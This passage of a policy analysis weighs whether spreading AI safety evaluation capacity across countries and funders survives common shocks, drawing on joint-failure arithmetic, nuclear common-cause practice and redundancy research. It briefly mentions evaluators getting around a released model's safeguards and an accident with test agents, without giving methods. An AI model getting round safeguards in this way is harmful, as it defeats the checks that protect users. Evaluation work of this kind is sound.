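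These results are less decisive than they seem. For several countries, including Sweden and Spain, the t copula fits only slightly better than the Gaussian one, which has no tail dependence. Liu and colleagues also built the global index from the same 20 national indices, so part of the link between them is automatic. The worst 1% of the period covers only about two months.

Tail dependence can also change over time. *Measuring co-dependencies of economic policy uncertainty in Latin American countries* (Çekin, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020) found that tail dependence among Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico was more common before the 2008 crisis than after it. Even a good estimate for AI safety institutes might therefore be out of date by the next crisis.

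### Expert judgement, scenarios and maps

Nuclear engineers rely partly on judgement to estimate the probability of joint failures they have rarely seen. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the American nuclear regulator, draws on a database of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021. A preliminary review linked only about 10% of them to similar components in different reactor units. Until better research is available, the handbook's guidance is to multiply the usual estimates by 0.1 when a failure would have to spread between units. It also recommends checking how much the results depend on this choice.

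Analysts could make a similar adjustment for AI safety institutes by estimating the chance that two institutes under one government fail together, then reducing it for institutes in different countries. But they have far fewer than 341 past failures to guide them, so they would have to show results for a wide range of reductions.

The NRC also tells analysts not to lower their estimate of common-cause failure just because a duplicate component still works. A common cause usually has only a small chance of disabling the duplicate, so engineers would expect the duplicate to pass a test even if a common cause were present. Similarly, the British institute is still doing well after the American one lost its independence, but this is only weak evidence that they don't face the same pressures.

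Structured expert judgement would work best with specific questions. An organiser might ask, "If the British institute lost most of its funding in 2027, what is the chance that at least two others would do so within a year?" Experts would answer separately before discussing their reasons, so that the most confident person didn't sway the rest. Their answers could reveal risks that no index covers, such as a minister's private hostility. But experts who read the same news can share the same mistakes, and there are too few past failures to show whose forecasts deserve trust. Professional raters of political risk have a similar problem. Bruegel found that six ratings agreed poorly and disagreed most when risk was changing quickly.

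Institutions can use stress scenarios without estimating their probability. One scenario might combine a year-long American ban on sharing unreleased models with a halving of Coefficient Giving's grants. Each institution would write down which tests it could still run after a month and after a year. The answers would show how far the damage might spread, but only for events someone had thought of. Someone writing a scenario in 2024 might have included a hostile government but not an export order prompted by a jailbreak.

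A map of shared dependencies can help with this because it starts from what each institution needs, such as models, donors, chips, software and legal powers, rather than from a particular event. It marks the needs that several institutions share, much as nuclear engineers look for coupling factors between components. A map can show that two nonprofits have no donor in common, which rules out one way for them to fail together, but it can't show how likely a donor is to withdraw. It will probably also miss less tangible links, such as ministers who admire the same foreign leader.

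Maps and scenarios are probably the most useful substitutes for now, because they rely on facts that institutions can already check. Longer records and political indices are better for testing whether a proposed probability is plausible.

### Is the finance lesson only a metaphor?

Finance arguably offers only a metaphor for AI safety institutes. Longin and Solnik's estimate of tail dependence between stock markets does not help us estimate the figure for these institutes. Two of the main causes of joint market crashes, panic over prices and forced selling, are also absent among government institutes. The 2008 crisis shows that apparently separate things can fail together, but it does not show that these institutes will.

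However, the arithmetic of joint failure, including the common-shock floor, does not depend on the comparison with finance. It applies to anything that can fail, including government institutes.

But the arithmetic doesn't determine how high the floor is. If the chance of a common shock were only 0.01% a year, five institutes that each had a 10% risk of closing would all close together about once in 9,000 years. Spreading would then work almost as well as its supporters hope. Such strong protection depends on the common risk being very small, and three quiet years are almost no evidence for that assumption. For model access, the institutes' shared reliance on American companies is evidence against it.

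## Which ways of spreading capacity survive a common shock?

One institute that is immune to a common shock protects a network better than several that are exposed to it. In the five-institute example, the common shock closes all five in 3% of years. Suppose we replace the five with three. Two face the same risks as before, and the third is immune to the common shock but has a 10% chance each year of closing for local reasons.

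The two exposed institutes both close in about 3.5% of years. The third closes in only a tenth of those years, because its risk is independent of theirs. All three therefore close together in about 0.35% of years, less than an eighth of the rate for five exposed institutes. Even if the third institute's local risk were 50% a year, all three would close together in about 1.75% of years, which is still less often than the five.

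Complete immunity is probably rare, though. Suppose the common shock closes the third institute half the time, and we reduce its local risk so that its total risk stays at 10%. When the shock strikes, the third institute closes with probability 54% (50% from the shock and 4% from local trouble when the shock spares it). The shock has a 3% chance of striking, so the chance that it strikes and all three institutes close is 1.6%. Adding the chance that all three close for separate local reasons brings the total to about 1.7%. This preserves half of the gain that complete immunity offered over the five exposed institutes.

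| Share of common shocks that close the third institute | Yearly chance that all three close |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 2.3% |
| All | 3.0% |

The risk of total closure rises almost linearly with an institute's exposure to the shock, so partial protection is worth having. But planners can easily overestimate immunity. If they think an institute is fully immune when one shock in ten would close it, the true chance of total closure is nearly double their estimate.

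### Protection that doesn't depend on location

Moving an institute abroad protects it from one government. Other shocks require other protections, most of which would also help an institute that stays where it is.

A legal right of access like the EU's is one kind, although an American export control would probably override it.

Money that an institute already holds is harder to take away than money a government has promised. Canada's five-year budget might sustain its institute through one bad election, but a later government could still cancel what it hadn't paid. An endowment offers more protection. The British Parliament created Nesta, an innovation body, in 1998 with an endowment of National Lottery money. When a new government cut the number of public bodies after 2010, it turned Nesta into an independent charity, which still operates. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need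 $250 million to replace the American institute's $10 million budget. That is less than Coefficient Giving granted to AI safety in 2025, but it would commit 25 years' worth of budgets to securing one small institute.

The law can protect what an institution publishes as well as its existence. Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, decides for itself what to examine, and ministers can't dismiss its head without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The American AI safety institute had no comparable protection when officials told it to stop publishing. A legislature can repeal such a law, but only in public, and the record of central banks suggests that governments don't often do so.

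For nonprofits, a second funder may matter more than a second country. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run jointly with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer. (Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which have some international influence but don't lead in AI.) The sum is about a fortieth of Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025. A new funder lowers a nonprofit's exposure only if its money comes from a separate fortune from the existing funder's.

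Published work can outlast the support of any one government. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report. The United States refused to endorse it, as Franklin (2026) noted on the Effective Altruism Forum, but other governments could still use it. In June, policy advisers discussed it at the British High Commission in Ottawa.

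Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best protection against losing access. An evaluator with a copy can keep testing it whatever the developer or a government later decides. But judging by the British institute's cyber tests, an evaluator with only open models would see a new danger about half a year late. Developers can also stop publishing weights. In one scenario from CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, open-weight developers become more careful about what they release because they are concerned about their reputation and access to markets. That might be good for safety, but it could leave evaluators with less to test.

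An institute can also make itself useful to ministers who don't care about AI safety. Whittlestone suggests work that also serves another goal, such as tracking what AI can do, which helps a government spot commercial trends and foreign threats. Whittlestone insists that the benefit must be genuine and warns against presenting safety policies as something else. The other goal could also take over. The American institute gained a role in economic competition, which may have helped it keep its budget, but its mandate moved away from safety.

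Each of these protections leaves some shock uncovered, so it helps to protect different institutes in different ways. Suppose a fourth institute joins the two exposed ones and the half-protected one, and it too closes in half of common shocks. If whether it closes in a shock is independent of whether the half-protected one does, all four close in about 0.9% of years. If the same shocks close both, the figure is 1.5%, hardly better than the 1.7% without the fourth institute. A single decision could not easily disable both an EU body with a legal right of access and an endowed nonprofit that tests downloaded models. Two nonprofits whose endowments hold the same technology shares would be much easier to disable together.

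### How quickly can an institute come back?

An institute that a government can rebuild within a year needs less protection than one whose specialists would scatter. If a common shock has a 3% chance of happening each year and the five exposed institutes take a year to rebuild, such shocks leave the world without any institute about 3% of the time. If rebuilding takes ten years because governments have to train new people, the share rises to about 23%. This share depends only on the yearly chance of the shock multiplied by the years of rebuilding, so cutting the rebuilding time from ten years to one reduces it as much as cutting the yearly chance from 3% to 0.3%.

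Slow recovery also removes most of the advantage of having an immune institute. The next table gives the chance that every institute is closed at the same time at some point in a decade:

| Network | Closed institutes reopen the next year | Closed institutes never reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Five, all exposed | 26% | 29% |
| Three, one of them immune | 3.5% | 30% |
| Five, one of them immune | 3.0% | 21% |

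If closed institutes are never replaced, three institutes, one of them immune to the common shock, do slightly worse than five exposed ones. This is because the immune institute still has a 65% chance of closing for local reasons over ten years. Reducing exposure therefore works better than adding institutes only if someone replaces the ones that close.

Real rebuilding times are hard to guess. Britain's institute recruited quickly at first, but it had a friendly government and plenty of money. If a hostile government closed an institute, many of its staff would probably take jobs at AI companies and might not want to risk public service again. A surviving institute could offer them temporary posts, so that they kept their skills and could return together. It could also hold copies of test sets too dangerous to publish. Both arrangements would have to be in place before the closure, but they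 would cost far less than founding another institute.

### Does duplication make government more reliable?

Critics of government usually see duplication as waste. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* cites an official count of 82 American federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and training. Most academic work on the subject recommends cutting such overlap as far as possible.

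The classic defence of redundancy is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau. It draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a machine can be more reliable than any of its parts if several identical units do the same calculation and the machine accepts the majority answer. Landau applied this to public agencies. He argued that each extra unit multiplies reliability while adding only its own cost, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

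Landau also argues that an organisation with no duplicate parts can't detect its own errors, because it has nothing to compare its results with. Acquisition Talk, a blog on American defence purchasing, gives rocket launches as an example. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and it took a competitor, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost under $100 million. Two AI safety institutes that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, even when no disaster threatens either of them.

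But the multiplication works only if the units fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down, passing control to an identical backup. The backup failed the same way a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA presentation, recommends backup units that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers, and share no control, power or location.

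Landau's opening story fits this advice better than the theory does. An airliner had trouble with its rudder, and the pilot landed safely by steering with other controls. A second rudder might have had the same fault. The other controls resembled the immune institute in the three-institute network because they did the same job by different means.

Redundancy can also make things worse. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined proposals to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks and identified three ways extra guards might reduce security.

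Adding a backup can introduce a new fault that disables the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan explains this with aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. An extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. AI safety institutes could have this problem, as the British institute's accident with its own test agents suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each institute has a 0.5% chance per year of causing an accident so serious that every government closes its institute. The yearly chance of such an accident is about 2.5% with five institutes and 4.9% with ten, so the common-shock floor would rise as the network grew.

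People also take less care when they think others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. If ten institutes test a model, each may assume that another has looked at the hard question. Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. A company might release a model sooner because several institutes had examined it, even if they had all run the same tests.

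Faults in idle backups can also go unnoticed. Downer's example is the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main slide and a reserve. The reserve could fail without anyone noticing, and American regulators complained that this left the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. An AI safety institute that exists mainly as insurance could likewise lose capacity unnoticed, so it should regularly run a full evaluation of an advanced model.

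Sagan warns that extra guards can do harm, but he doesn't show where the harm begins to outweigh the benefit. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each extra guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, protection would climb to nearly 100% and stay there. Guards in a larger force can also watch each other better, for instance by never leaving one person alone with a critical task. The published version of the simulation, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't measure how strong these effects are in real guard forces.

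A single employer can choose how many nuclear guards to hire, but national AI safety institutes answer to different governments, and nobody decides how many there should be. I'd guess that shirking is the most serious of Sagan's problems with redundancy for these institutes, because governments can free-ride on each other's.

### The case against spreading

A protected institute is a poor backup if it is too small to do the work. Suppose the immune institute in the three-institute network can't test the most advanced models alone. The chance that every institute is closed is still 0.35%, but the chance that nobody can test those models is 3.5%, because both capable institutes are exposed to the common shock. That is slightly worse than having five capable institutes that all share the same risk.

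Distance is another disadvantage. An evaluator's influence depends partly on whether a company's engineers trust it enough to change a model based on its findings, and that trust is harder to build from another continent. So a remote institute may survive a political crisis in Washington but still have very little effect on what American companies do.

Protecting one institute properly also reduces the network's useful output in ordinary years, because the money would have done more good in the strongest team. Suppose the network loses 5% of its output every year this way, and the protection lowers the yearly chance of total closure from 3% to 0.35%. That prevents about one year of total closure every 38 years, so the protection is worthwhile only if avoiding a year with no institute is worth at least 1.9 years of the whole network's normal output. I think that's plausible if the closure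 could come when a dangerous new model appears, and doubtful otherwise.

This objection applies more to private donors than to governments. A foundation can choose between a strong team in London and a new one in Ottawa. But if the Canadian government closed its institute, it wouldn't send the savings to Britain, so for public money the alternative to a weaker institute is often no institute.

### Can middle powers affect what happens?

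In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argues that safety advocates in middle powers have mostly tried to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. They have tried to do this through laws such as the EU's AI Act, international treaties and pressure on the United States. Leicht thinks this could work only while few politicians were paying attention. Now that politicians are paying attention, a company that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask the American government for protection, and Europeans have to fear retaliation.

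Leicht also argues that these attempts do harm. In the United States, they let opponents portray AI safety as a European import. In the middle powers, they make it look as though advocates want to use their country's limited influence on a global cause. Leicht would rather advocates helped their governments defend against misuse of AI, avoid economic ruin if income moves to American companies, and keep the peace. He believes they can't pursue both programmes equally well, because skilled people and money are scarce and credibility is even scarcer.

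This argument leaves room for AI safety institutes abroad. An institute that warns its own government about attacks that a new model makes possible does the kind of work Leicht recommends, and the government has a selfish reason to keep it. But if Leicht is right, such an institute insures against losing knowledge and defences, though not against losing influence over the companies, so no number of foreign institutes could replace an American one that companies had to listen to.

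The events of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic reportedly released Fable 5 even though British evaluators had got around its safeguards, but British lobbying later seems to have won back access to new models. Regaining access is a smaller achievement than changing how a company builds its models, but a middle power with a strong institute evidently had some bargaining power.

Franklin argues the opposite, though without addressing Leicht's essay. The rift between the United States and Europe may lead China to take European governments more seriously as independent partners. If those governments could agree on basic safety measures with China, American companies that favour caution would have a better argument at home, and a later president might join. Franklin admits this relies on "a heavy dose of hope". Leicht's objection that Washington won't let others set its rules applies to the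 final step, in which the United States joins, but not to the first.

People who work on AI policy seem divided. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers at the June meeting in Ottawa supported such a coalition. One adviser conceded that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another participant said that worried employees of the leading American companies wanted middle powers to step in. Both could be right, since employees may want outside pressure even if it wouldn't be effective.

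Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a more modest proposal to use the existing network of AI safety institutes to share information about threats and support rapid response teams across borders. Most of Leicht's criticism doesn't apply to this proposal because it requires no power over American companies, and it would give governments a practical reason to keep their institutes open. However, Chatham House notes that Britain and the EU got their access to restricted models from the companies, while most other countries had none.

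After the shutdown of Fable 5, Leicht considered in *The Moonshot* the much more expensive idea that middle powers might have to build their own leading models. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Responding in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts that estimate but worries that such a high cost will lead governments to do nothing. The response proposes that they first pool what they already control in the AI supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment, and use it to bargain for access to American models.

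The Dutch case shows how hard this bargaining would be. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet guywj concedes that having it gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure. A coalition might do better than one country, but the United States could try to win over its members one at a time. That could also wreck Leicht's project, and guywj mainly argues that trying the bargaining first would be a much cheaper way to find out whether a coalition would hold together.

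A bargaining coalition could lower or raise AI safety institutes' exposure to a common shock. If the coalition won a firm agreement on access, it would be harder for a single American official to cut off Britain or Japan. But if the talks broke down, the US government would have a reason to punish every member, and institutes that might otherwise have lost access at different times could lose it at the same time.
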